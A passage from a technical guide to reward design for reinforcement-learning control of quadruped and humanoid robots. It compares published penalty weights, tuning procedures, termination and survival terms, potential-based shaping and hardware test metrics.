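The calculation assumes that vertical speed is measured along gravity, as in the paper's table. Isaac Lab measures it along the body's own vertical axis, so a robot moving with its body parallel to the staircase receives no penalty. If the reward also contains a strong tilt term, the robot is penalized in either posture, because a level body rises along its own vertical axis and a pitched body is tilted.

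Penalties on roll and pitch rates discourage rocking and shaking, such as Cassie's trembling pelvis, but not a steady lean. A body that rocks 5 degrees to either side twice a second reaches about 1.1 rad/s, which reduces the reward by up to 0.06 at the common weight of −0.05. If the penalty is too strong, the robot is slow to pitch its body at the start of a slope and to rotate it back after a push.

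A related term penalizes the difference between the body's height and a target height. Rudin and colleagues report that before they tuned the weights, their policies often walked with the body unreasonably high or low. On rough ground, the program has to measure height from the terrain below, because a fixed target in world coordinates would penalize a robot for standing on a step. Isaac Lab supports this with simulated range sensors.

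### Limits and unwanted contacts

A joint that reaches the end of its range hits a mechanical stop, which can damage the gears. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's early training runs, the Go1 reached its joint limits for single time steps, so they added a penalty of 100 for every joint at its limit. Isaac Lab instead penalizes the angle by which a joint exceeds a soft limit, which the designer sets somewhat inside the real one. A policy that only partly corrects the violation therefore still receives a higher reward, whereas a fixed penalty per joint stays the same until the joint leaves its limit. With either penalty, the robot gives up some of its range, which matters on high steps. ANYmal's legs, for example, are close to the end of their range on stairs 0.2 m high.

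For joint speed, Isaac Lab also caps the counted excess at 1 rad/s per joint, so that one wild movement does not produce an enormous penalty. Its torque-limit term compares the torque that the spring-damper rule demands with the torque that the motor model delivers. The difference is zero until the motor saturates, so unlike the ordinary torque penalty this term leaves a heavy but feasible push alone. It works only when the motor model computes both values explicitly. (An engineer can also enforce limits outside the reward.)

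An unwanted contact is one made by any part of the robot other than the soles of its feet. The Go1's shins scraped the ground when it walked backwards, until Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalized thigh and calf contacts. Rudin and colleagues also count a foot hitting a vertical surface, such as the front of a stair, as a collision. They treat contact with the robot's main body as a fall, which ends the episode.

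The collision penalty usually applies only to contacts above a small force. If the penalty is too strong, the robot lifts its legs much higher than necessary or avoids obstacles that it could step over. The penalty also interferes with learning to stand up from the ground, because the robot must first push itself up with its knees or elbows.

### Hard landings

A 1 kg foot that lands at 0.5 m/s and stops in 5 milliseconds produces an average force of 100 newtons, on top of the weight it then carries. If the leg yields and the foot takes 10 milliseconds to stop, the average force halves. The designer can penalize either the force or the landing speed.

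Isaac Lab penalizes only contact force above a threshold, so ordinary standing incurs no penalty. It uses the largest force in the sensor's recent history, since an impact can begin and end between two control steps. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz sum the squared force over all feet, which also penalizes standing. For a 12 kg robot with their weight of −0.00002, the penalty is 0.07 for standing on four feet, 0.14 for standing on two, and 1.8 for a foot landing with 300 newtons of force. The small difference between two and four feet favors gaits that keep more feet on the ground. If the weight is too high, the robot shuffles and avoids running, because every running gait includes landings.

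Simulated impact forces depend strongly on the time step and the stiffness of the simulated ground. The speed of the foot just before touchdown depends on neither, so it is more reliable to penalize, though it doesn't measure how well the leg absorbs the shock. A strong penalty on landing speed makes the robot lower its feet slowly. This is a drawback when the ground is lower than expected, as when descending stairs, because the robot needs the new foothold quickly.

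### Rewards for lifting the feet

Most of these penalties are smallest when the robot hardly moves its legs, so a policy trained with all of them tends to shuffle in tiny steps or drag a foot. Rudin and colleagues saw dragging legs in their policies. Designers counter this with positive reward terms.

The commonest rewards foot air time:

Σ (air time − threshold)

The program usually gives this reward when a foot lands. With the threshold of 0.5 seconds that Rudin and colleagues chose, a step of 0.3 seconds gives −0.2 and a step of 0.6 seconds gives +0.1, so the term favors longer, less frequent steps. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set the threshold at 0.175 seconds for the smaller Go1. The same term would reward marching on the spot when the robot is commanded to stand still, so the H1 code in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* sets it to zero when the commanded speed is small. If the term's weight is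 too high, the robot prances or hops to keep its feet in the air.

A foot can stay in the air for half a second and still pass only a millimetre above the floor, where it will catch on a carpet edge. A clearance term rewards lifting the swinging foot to a target height, which is 0.08 m for the Go1. Higher steps take more energy, but a target suited to flat ground is too low for stairs. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz print the formula as exp(−Σ(height − 0.08)). As printed, this is largest when the feet stay on the ground, so it is probably missing a square or an absolute value.

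They also reward a particular gait, in which certain pairs of feet touch the ground together. This term has a weight of 10, the largest positive weight in their list. It quickly rules out limping and dragging, but it also prevents the policy from adapting its gait to its speed. Rudin and colleagues have no such term, and their policies always settled on a trot.

### What humanoids add

A quadruped's command determines much of what its legs do, but a humanoid can follow the same command with its arms in almost any position, so without another term the arms may flail or stick out. Sabatini and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute deviation of the arm, torso and hip joints from their default angles, and for the G1 they include the fingers. An absolute penalty keeps pulling a joint until it reaches its default angle, whereas a squared penalty almost vanishes near that angle.

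The pull toward the default joint angles can be strong. The weight for the H1's arms is −0.2. If its eight arm joints are each 0.3 radian from their defaults, the penalty is 0.48, nearly half the reward for perfect speed tracking. The robot will then hold its arms stiffly and can hardly use them for balance. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a page of practical notes, recommends a weight closer to zero if the arms should move.

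Many quadrupeds have small rounded feet whose orientation hardly matters, but a humanoid has flat soles. If a sole lands on its edge, the support area shrinks to a line and the ankle twists. The usual penalty applies the body-tilt formula, gₓ² + g_y², in the foot's frame while the foot touches the ground. On a slope it has the same defect as the body-tilt term, because it penalizes a sole that lies flat on the ground. The lists for the H1 and G1 have no such term, but both penalize joint angles beyond soft limits, which for the G1 apply to the ankles.

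Impacts are more serious for a humanoid because each step can put its whole weight on one foot. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, which lists reward terms for a humanoid, includes penalties on excessive contact force, stumbling, self-collision (since arms can hit the torso), and the angular momentum of the whole robot. Swinging the arms can reduce angular momentum by balancing the legs, so the angular momentum penalty may conflict with the one on arm posture. Menlo also warns against rewarding behavior that requires sensors, joint ranges or reaction times the hardware does not have.

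Two-legged robots can need extra reward terms to start walking at all. When Rudin and colleagues moved their training from quadrupeds to Cassie, the robot walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. Sabatini and colleagues leave the vertical-speed penalty out of both their humanoid lists, perhaps because a two-legged robot's body rises and falls with every step. Even these longer lists are incomplete, since the same researchers note that G1 policies with high rewards did not always move naturally.

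### Comparing published lists

The table lists every term Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal C, alongside the corresponding weights that Escontrela and colleagues used for the A1 and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used for the Go1. The A1 weights come from the reward whose 13 added terms ended the vibration described earlier.

| Term | ANYmal C (2021) | A1 (2022) | Go1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1 | 1 | 5 |
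| Turning-rate tracking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Foot air time | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Vertical speed | −4 | −2 | – |
| Roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | −0.05 | −2 |
| Body tilt | – | −0.01 | −5 |
| Torque | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | −0.0005 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.001 | −0.00000025 | −0.0002 |
| Joint speed | −0.001 | – | −0.015 |
| Action rate | −0.25 | −0.01 | −1.5 |
| Unwanted contacts | −0.001 | −1 | thigh −10, calf −1 |

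The Go1 policy's penalty weights are 50 times as large as the A1 policy's for torque, 800 times for acceleration and 150 times for action rate. But the two lists apply these weights to different quantities, so a larger weight does not necessarily mean a harsher penalty.

One difference is whether the penalties use plain or squared norms. If x₁ to x₁₂ are the torques of the twelve joints, the plain norm is √(x₁² + … + x₁₂²), and the squared norm is the same without the root, so it grows much faster. Rudin and colleagues print squared norms for all the motion penalties. Escontrela and colleagues modelled their reward on Rudin's, but they print plain norms for everything except vertical speed, and their list has more terms and mostly different weights.

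The plain norms are probably a misprint for squared norms. Sabatini and colleagues use the same three weights for ANYmal (−0.00001 for torque, −0.00000025 for acceleration and −0.01 for action rate) with squared norms. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, from the manual for the legged-robot training framework LeggedGym-Ex, also defines the torque and action rate penalties as sums of squares. A plain norm would also have made the acceleration penalty almost useless against vibration. If all twelve joints reach 890 rad/s², the value calculated earlier for a swing at 15 cycles per second, the penalty is 0.0008 with a plain norm and 2.4 with a squared norm.

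Escontrela and colleagues' table has other errors of this kind. Its torque-limit term takes the smaller of an absolute value and zero, so it is always zero. Its contact-force term grows when the force is below the limit. The code is a better source than the table for reproducing the baseline.

The reward table in Rudin and colleagues' paper is also hard to take literally. If all twelve joints reach the 16 rad/s² of a gentle walking swing at the same time, their squared accelerations add up to about 3,000. At a weight of −0.001, the penalty then peaks at 3, twice the reward of 1.5 for perfect tracking, and a policy trained that way would hardly walk. The table defines action rate as the squared rate of change of the joint targets, but the unit is unclear. The penalty for the same gentle swing peaks at 4.7 if the rate is in radians per second, but at only 0.002 if it is the change per control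 step of 0.02 seconds, because the factor of 50 between the two units becomes 2,500 when squared.

An engineer can compare lists fairly by computing each penalty for the same movement and dividing it by the weight of the speed term. The next table shows the results for the three penalties, using the same values for all twelve joints. The Go1 penalties are calculated as plain norms, as printed.

| Movement | A1 list as printed | A1 list with squares | Go1 list |
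|---|---|---|---|
| Torque of 5 newton-metres | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Acceleration of 16 rad/s² (walking) | 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Acceleration of 890 rad/s² (vibration) | 0.08% | 240% | 12% |
| Change of 0.5 in each output | 1.7% | 3% | 52% |

With squares, the A1 list is slightly stricter than the Go1 list on torque, even though its torque weight is 50 times smaller. On acceleration, the A1 list is more lenient for walking but about 20 times stricter for vibration. Action rate is the only term on which the Go1 list is clearly stricter, as its designers intended.

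Even this comparison is approximate. The same movement produces a different action-rate penalty on a robot whose outputs are scaled differently. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz write their penalties with single vertical bars, which could mean a sum of absolute values instead of a Euclidean norm. If all twelve joints had equal values, that reading would make their percentages about 3.5 times as large. They also reward gait and foot clearance, so the speed term makes up a smaller share of the positive reward than in the other lists.

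The appropriate torque weight also depends on the robot's size. The A1 has about a quarter of ANYmal C's mass. If its torques are also a quarter as large, their squares are a sixteenth as large, so the same torque weight has much less effect. Sabatini and colleagues use a torque weight 20 times as large for the A1 as for ANYmal, which roughly compensates for this. Rudin and colleagues instead reduced the torque penalty when they trained the A1, and they do not explain why.

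## Setting the weights

Published weights are a starting point, but they may fail on another robot. In *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards*, a user of Orbit, Isaac Lab's predecessor, describes training the small quadruped Solo12 with ANYmal's reward terms. After several falls, the robot ended up standing still even though it was rewarded for following velocity commands, and the user did not know why.

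A weight sets how much a penalty counts relative to the task reward, so only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every weight, including the task reward's, leaves the best policy unchanged. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore fixed the penalty for a fall at 1 and tuned only the other weights.

### The procedure

The engineer first trains with the task reward and few or no penalties until the simulated robot follows its commands, even if its gait is ugly. If the robot can't learn to move even with no penalties, the penalty weights aren't the cause. *Tutorial 6*, a guide on Menlo's forum, recommends a similar order, starting with the terms for velocity tracking and an upright body, then adding those for stepping and foot contact, and finally those for smoothness and safety.

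The next step is to log what each term contributes after weighting. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, for example, keeps a separate record for every reward term. An average per control step is more useful than a total per episode, because the total also grows when the robot learns to stay upright longer. If the robot visibly vibrates and the acceleration penalty is a thousandth of the tracking reward, the penalty's weight is too low to matter.

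Designers then add penalties one at a time, each to correct a fault they have observed. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with a Unitree Go2 in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*. The robot splayed its thighs outwards when it ran fast, so they added a term for the hip joints. Its body sagged at high speed on flat ground, so they raised the weight on the body-height term.

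After adding each term, the engineer changes one weight, retrains and checks the whole log again, including the other terms. All the penalties are subtracted from the same tracking reward, so doubling one of them may make a gait's total penalty outweigh its tracking reward. A factor of ten is a sensible first change when the right order of magnitude is unknown, and a factor of two or three after that.

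Each setting needs several training runs with different seeds (the starting values of the random number generator), since identical weights can produce different policies. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid ten times with each of three rewards. With the simplest reward, the ten final scores had a variance of 2.025, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. If an engineer compared three runs at the old weight with three at the new one, that much variation would give the difference in average score a standard error of about 1.2, so an improvement of one point could easily be luck.

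Changing a weight changes the scale of the total reward, so Jeon and colleagues scored every policy on the same fixed set of terms. They also needed to watch the gaits, because the policies trained on the simplest reward scored slightly better than one of the alternatives even though they ran with their legs turned inwards.

### A worked example

The accelerations in this example are illustrative. Wu and colleagues give squared joint acceleration a weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the same value as in the A1 and ANYmal lists, next to a weight of 1 for speed tracking. Suppose a smooth gait accelerates each of twelve joints at 100 rad/s², and a vibrating one at 1,000 rad/s². The penalties per control step are

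smooth: 12 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 100² = 0.03

vibrating: 12 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000² = 3.0

The penalty equals 3 per cent of the maximum speed reward for the smooth gait and three times that maximum for the vibrating gait. The next table gives results for different weights.

| Weight | Smooth gait pays | Vibrating gait pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 | 3.0 |
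| 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 30 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 300 |

In the A1 experiment, the vibrating robot tracked its command slightly better, which added about 0.06 to its reward per step. At the lowest weight in the table, the penalty for vibration is only 0.03, so vibrating would still increase the total reward. At the highest weight, the penalty for even the smooth gait exceeds the reward for perfect tracking, so the robot gets a higher total by not walking. The usable weights between these extremes span about a factor of a thousand.

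The usable range is this wide because squaring makes the two gaits' penalties differ by a factor of 100. Other faults produce smaller differences. If a crouching gait has only twice the squared torque of an upright one and the other numbers stay the same, the usable range shrinks to about a factor of ten. Computing the penalty for both the wanted and the unwanted movement before the first training run is worthwhile, because the ratio between them indicates how carefully the weight must be chosen.

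### The standing trap

A robot that stands still avoids most penalties and still receives part of the usual tracking reward. Several groups compute this reward as exp(−4e²), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in m/s. One example is *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which trained an A1 to walk with prescribed patterns of footfalls. When the commanded speed is 0.5 m/s, standing still earns 0.37 per time step and perfect tracking earns 1, so walking is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.63 in penalties. This limit is much smaller at lower commanded speeds.

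| Commanded speed (m/s) | Standing earns, exp(−4e²) | Most that walking may cost | The same limit with exp(−e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The trap need not swallow the whole policy, which can learn to walk when the command is fast and ignore it when it is slow. If walking costs P more than standing at any speed, standing pays better when the commanded speed is below

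v = ½ √(−ln(1 − P))

For P = 0.1 this threshold is 0.16 m/s, and for P = 0.3 it is 0.30 m/s. If a robot follows commands to walk quickly but doesn't respond to a gentle push on the joystick, its penalties may be somewhat too high.

The range of training commands also matters. A standing robot earns 0.75 on average if forward commands are uniformly distributed up to 0.5 m/s, but 0.44 if they go up to 1 m/s. Wu and colleagues still had a good reason to start with slow commands. When they trained with the full range of ±1 m/s from the beginning, the robot leapt about and moved its legs at high frequency, whereas starting at ±0.5 m/s led to steadier gaits. They also chose the commands within each episode so that a robot following them would travel far enough to move on to harder terrain, which removes many of the slow commands.

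On difficult terrain, they made the speed term more tolerant by writing 4e² as e²/σ and raising σ above its usual 0.25. At σ = 0.5 and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, a robot that is 0.5 m/s too slow earns 0.61 instead of 0.37. Standing still earns 0.14 instead of 0.02, so the extra tolerance does little to encourage it at this speed. The tolerance would matter more at a commanded speed of 0.3 m/s, where standing still would earn 0.84.

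Some terms counter the trap by penalizing a robot for standing when it should move. Tang and colleagues penalize each foot that is on the ground when the prescribed pattern has it in the air, or the reverse. In their trotting patterns, each foot is down for 50 to 70 per cent of the cycle, so a standing robot's feet are wrongly on the ground 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and it loses 0.3 to 0.5 per step. Under a command of 0.5 m/s, that cancels most or all of the 0.37 it earns for speed.

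A robot may also stop because it is likely to fall if it continues. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes policies that stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams. A common remedy is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal position, but this robot could not measure its position. The researchers instead added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the commanded speed, so that crossing slowly brought a higher reward than waiting.

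*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) replaces the velocity command with a target location and gives the task reward only at the end of the episode. A robot standing away from the target gets no task reward, however low its penalties, and moving more smoothly along the way doesn't reduce the task reward. But walking incurs larger penalties than standing at every time step, so the robot has an incentive to wait and arrive just in time. The robot is also unlikely to find the reward by chance when it comes only at the end, so the researchers reward any movement towards the target at first, and remove that term when the task reward reaches half its maximum.

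### Raising the penalties gradually

Hwangbo and colleagues found that the robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high. They explain standing still as a local optimum. A robot that can't yet walk gets no reward for a clumsy partial step and is penalized for it, so small random variations lead it back to standing, even when a finished gait would earn a higher total reward.

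Their remedy was a curriculum, a schedule that makes the problem harder as training proceeds. They multiply every cost by a factor k, except the cost that expresses the objective, which for walking is the velocity error. The same factor scales the random disturbances. It starts at 0.3, and after each training iteration the program replaces it with

k ← k^0.997

After j iterations the factor is therefore 0.3 raised to the power 0.997ʲ.

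| Iteration | Factor k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 1,500 | 0.99 |

The factor's starting value should be low enough to keep the robot from settling into standing still, and Hwangbo and colleagues set it by watching the first hundred iterations. They choose the exponent so that the factor reaches about 0.9 or more by the end of training. With an exponent of 0.997, the factor passes 0.9 after about 810 iterations. For a run of 300 iterations, an exponent of 0.992 would bring it to about 0.9. They suspect many other rising schedules would work about as well.

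Suppose the tracking reward is exp(−4e²), the command is 0.5 m/s, and a beginner's gait incurs 1.0 more in penalties than standing when the penalties have full weight. Walking can earn at most 0.63 more tracking reward than standing, so at full weight this gait is not worth learning. At the start of the curriculum the extra penalty is only 0.3, and it stays below 0.63 for about 320 iterations. In that time the robot can learn to walk and begin to reduce its penalties. If the gait's extra penalty is still 1.0 when the curriculum factor reaches 1, standing is again the better choice. The curriculum helps training find a gait that is worthwhile under the final weights, but it can't help if no such gait exists.

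A schedule can also lower a weight during training. Wu and colleagues penalize vertical speed while the robot learns to walk, then reduce the penalty's weight to zero once the robot walks stably, so that the penalty doesn't hinder climbing. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) instead adapts the weights during training to keep the robot within set limits.

### When falling pays

Ending the episode with a fall lowers the robot's return if the rewards to come would have been positive, and raises it if they would have been negative. The vibrating robot in the worked example incurs penalties of 3.0 per step and earns at most 1 for its speed, so its total reward is at best −2 per step. At that reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, its return is −200 if it never falls and about −19 if it falls after ten steps. Training will therefore push it towards falling quickly, unless it happens to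 find a calmer movement first.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots this effect for an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to balance. With negative rewards and early termination, a false optimum appears at which the controller ends the episode as soon as it can. The paper argues that earlier work hadn't stressed this danger enough. Letting episodes continue after a fall would remove the incentive. But *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper on animated characters, points out that most of the early training data would then show a character struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on situations that don't matter.

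One common remedy is to replace any negative total with zero, which LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* does by default. Falling can then never earn more than carrying on. But this also hides the differences between negative totals. If the vibrating robot halves its penalty from 3.0 to 1.5, its total rises from −2 to −0.5, but it receives zero both times. If every random variation the robot tries has a negative total, it learns nothing from the penalties. This problem is visible only if the engineer logs the total before negative values are replaced. Any extra penalty for falling has to be added after the replacement, because otherwise the program removes it along with the other negative rewards.

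### Termination costs and survival bonuses

Another remedy is to penalize the fall itself. To deter the vibrating robot from falling, this penalty would have to exceed 200, the discounted sum of the penalties for carrying on. The required size depends strongly on the discount factor. With Hwangbo and colleagues' factor of 0.9988, a constant penalty at every step adds up to 833 times its value, so their termination penalty of 1 outweighs an endless run of other penalties only if those average less than 0.0012 per step.

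The length of the control step can also distort a penalty. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), which trains a robot to back away from collapsing ground, multiplies the weighted sum of its reward terms by the control step of 0.02 seconds. A fall happens only once, so a weight of −4 would produce a penalty of only 0.08. To prevent this, the researchers define the fall term as 1 divided by the control step, so the robot receives the full penalty of 4.

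A large penalty for falling can again trap the robot in standing still. At a command of 0.5 m/s and a discount factor of 0.99, standing forever has a return of 37. Suppose a robot early in training earns the full reward of 1 per time step for walking until it falls. With no termination penalty, it has to walk for 46 time steps to beat standing, or 0.9 seconds at 50 time steps per second. With a penalty of 10 it has to last 55 time steps, and with a penalty of 100 about 115, or 2.3 seconds. A robot that has just started to walk will rarely stay up that long. This may be why Solo12 stopped moving after several falls. At a command of 1 m/s and with no termination penalty, two time steps are enough, because standing earns almost nothing.

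A survival bonus is a constant reward for every step on which the robot is still up. *HuMBLE* (2026) includes one to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive. Over a long horizon, the bonus is equivalent to a penalty for falling. A bonus of b per step is worth b/(1 − γ) to a robot that never falls, and a robot that falls loses the bonuses for all later steps. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 has the same effect on the best policy as a termination penalty of 100. A bonus of 5 corresponds to a penalty of 500, and the beginner's walk would then have to last 4.5 seconds to beat standing.

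*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a plane, and tests the trained policies without the bonus. The figure trained with a bonus of 1 clearly did best. When trained with no bonus, it struggled to discover a basic gait, and with 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. The best value won't carry over, because the researchers used a simple figure and a training algorithm other than PPO. However, a bonus much larger than the speed reward would also be a bad choice for a real robot, because the policy could collect the bonus and neglect the rest of the reward.

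An episode can also end because time runs out, and the program shouldn't treat that as a fall. In that case, Rudin and colleagues add the critic's prediction of future reward, as if the robot had kept walking. This raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, avoid negative totals by changing the formula. They trained Mini Cheetah, a light quadruped that reached 3.75 m/s on normal flat ground, with

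r = r₊ × exp(0.2 × r₋)

where r₊ is the sum of the positive terms and r₋ the sum of the penalties, a negative number. With no penalties the robot keeps all of r₊. With penalties of −1 it keeps 82 per cent, with −5 it keeps 37 per cent, and with −20 about 2 per cent. The result is never negative, so an additional step on its feet always earns the robot something. Ji and colleagues also subtract 10 when any part of the robot other than its knees and feet touches the ground. Their two tracking terms pay up to 6 per step, so for a robot that walks well this charge is worth less than two steps. Most of the loss from a fall comes from the reward it would have earned later.

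In this form the penalties automatically become stricter as the robot's tracking improves. The first unit of penalty takes away 18 per cent of the positive reward, which is 1.1 when the robot earns 6 but only 0.18 when it earns 1, so smoothness matters more as the robot gets better at its task. The effect resembles Hwangbo and colleagues' curriculum, but there is no schedule to tune. The drawback is that the exponential is nearly flat at very high penalties. For a robot with r₊ = 6, reducing the penalties from 20 to 19 raises the reward by only 0.02.

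Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, adopted the formula because they worried that a robot overwhelmed by penalties might abandon its task or end the episode early. They print it with a factor of 0.02 instead of 0.2, which, taken literally, would make the penalties negligible. Their weight for squared joint acceleration is −5 × 10⁻⁹, so twelve joints vibrating at 1,000 rad/s² would give a penalty of 0.06, and multiplying by 0.02 would reduce the reward by only about 0.1 per cent. They probably divide by 0.02. That would make the effective weight −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for acceleration, the value in the worked example, and −1 for a collision, as in Wu and colleagues' list. The vibrating robot would then keep 5 per cent of its task reward and the smooth one 97 per cent.

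Even when the penalties are combined with the tracking reward by multiplication, a robot can still score higher by standing still than by walking. Suppose speed tracking is the only positive term, with the form exp(−4e²), where e is the speed error, and walking adds P to the scaled penalties inside the exponential penalty factor. Walking at the commanded speed v then beats standing when P is less than 4v². This limit is 1 at 0.5 m/s and 4 at 1 m/s, compared with 0.63 and 0.98 when the terms are added. At 0.2 m/s, the two limits are nearly the same, at 0.16 and 0.15.

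The reward for turning adds to the advantage of standing still when penalties are multiplied in. A robot told to go straight ahead earns that reward in full whether it stands or walks. If the terms are added, the turning reward doesn't affect which behaviour scores higher. If they are multiplied, penalties for walking reduce the turning reward too. In Ji and colleagues' reward, speed and turning are each worth up to 3 points, and the speed term uses exp(−e²), which falls more gradually as the error grows. Under a command of 0.5 m/s straight ahead, standing earns 5.3 of the 6 points, so if penalties take more than 11 per cent of the reward for walking, standing earns more. Their robot trained on commands that gradually rose to 3.5 m/s, where standing earns only half the total.

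Some researchers multiply the reward terms instead of adding them. In *RL + Model-based Control* (2023), the reward is the product of a regularising factor and an imitation reward, which is itself a product of factors for body height, velocity, turning rate and foot positions. Multiplying prevents the robot from making up for a bad result on one quantity with a good result on another, which a sum would allow. But if the factor for foot positions is 0.05 and every other factor is at most 1, the total can't exceed 0.05, so the robot receives very little for improving its speed.

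### Potential-based shaping

Engineers sometimes add a term to guide learning, without wanting it to influence the finished gait. A reward for holding the body upright may help a humanoid through its first steps and then interfere with running, in which the body naturally rocks and leans. Potential-based shaping addresses this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state of the robot a score, such as how upright the body is, and pays for changes in that score:

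F = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The robot gains reward when it straightens up and loses it when it tips over. In the discounted sum of F over an episode, each score is added once and subtracted once, so all of them cancel except the score of the starting state. Because the policy can't change the starting state, the extra reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the policy that was best without it is still the best, whatever the function or its weight. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

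Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated MIT Humanoid with its arms fixed and ten leg joints under control. Every policy's reward combined velocity tracking with penalties for torque, action rate, exceeding joint or torque limits, and termination. Three optional terms guided the robot toward an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m, and straight, symmetrical legs. One group of policies received these terms as ordinary rewards, a second received them in potential form, and a third trained without them.

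The potential form sped up learning only marginally and ended with a slightly higher score on the common terms. The variance between its ten runs was 0.946, about half that of the ordinary form (1.905). Both forms corrected the inward-turned legs. The two forms differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one guiding term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Policies trained with the potential form performed similarly at almost every weight. With the ordinary form, high weights led the robot to maximise the guiding term at the expense of the rest of the reward, and the upright term did the most harm.

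The guarantee didn't strictly apply to these policies, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping formula while the training algorithm kept its discount of 0.99. They had found that using a γ below 1 in the formula could make learning unstable. A robot that holds a perfect posture then receives γΦ − Φ at every step, which is slightly negative if Φ is positive. With the mismatched discounts, the scores no longer cancel completely. Over a long episode, they add up to the ordinary reward at one hundredth (1 − 0.99) of its weight, plus a contribution from the starting state. This may explain much of the insensitivity, because even a tenfold increase leaves the guiding term weak. Jeon and colleagues instead attribute it to the rewards averaging close to zero as training progressed, which reduced their influence on the updates.

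The height reward had only a weak effect in potential form. The target height was 0.60 m, and the robot ran at an average of 0.596 m with the ordinary reward but 0.639 m with the potential form. The weaker effect is welcome if 0.60 m was only a rough guess to help learning, but not if the robot has to fit under something.

The potential form is unsuitable for penalties on vibration, torque or impact, although Jeon and colleagues recommend it wherever possible. Those penalties are meant to change which gait is best, and the potential form leaves the best gait unchanged. If the task reward alone is highest for a vibrating gait, the optimal gait will still vibrate. Suppose Φ is the negative of the acceleration penalty, and the robot alternates between steps with a penalty of 3 and steps with none. An ordinary penalty subtracts 3 from the reward on every other step. The potential form, with γ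 = 1, subtracts 3 when the acceleration rises and adds 3 back when it falls, so the net penalty for vibrating is zero. In their own benchmark, Jeon and colleagues left the penalties on torque, action rate and joint limits in the ordinary form.

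## Testing a policy before and on the robot

The total reward depends on the chosen weights, so engineers judge a finished policy by physical quantities and set an acceptable value for each in advance.

| Measure | Unit | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error | m/s | Root mean square of commanded minus actual speed |
| Cost of transport | none | Power / (weight × speed) |
| Sustained torque | % of continuous rating | √(average τ²) for each joint over a minute or more |
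| Peak torque | % of peak rating | Largest torque in each joint |
| Slip distance | mm per step | Horizontal foot speed × time, summed while the foot touches the ground |
| Peak contact force | multiples of body weight | Largest force on one foot / weight of the robot |
| Fast share of the actions | % | Spectral power above a chosen frequency / total power |
| Falls under pushes | % | Falls / pushes of a stated strength |

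Speed error depends on the command. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave the Go1 a speed command that varied as a sine wave for 35 seconds, and the robot followed with a small lag. If such a command has an amplitude of 1 m/s and a period of two seconds, a robot that matches it exactly but 0.1 seconds late has a speed error of up to 0.31 m/s. The same robot would show no error under a constant command.

Speed is hard to measure on hardware. Wu and colleagues fixed five markers to a Go2 and tracked them with twelve cameras. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) uses a cheaper method, measuring speed manually while the robot walks at constant speed. That robot, also a Go2, had no usable foot-contact signal either, so slip distance often has to come from the simulator or video.

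Torque needs more than one limit. The motor and gearbox maker ROBOTIS gives its gear reducers one rating for continuous load, a higher one for acceleration and braking, and another for the momentary peak in a collision or emergency stop. A limit on contact force has to suit the robot's weight. The reward function on Menlo's *Reward Design* page penalises forces above about 350 newtons on the company's Asimov humanoid. That limit would be far too strict for a 100 kg robot, which weighs 981 newtons.

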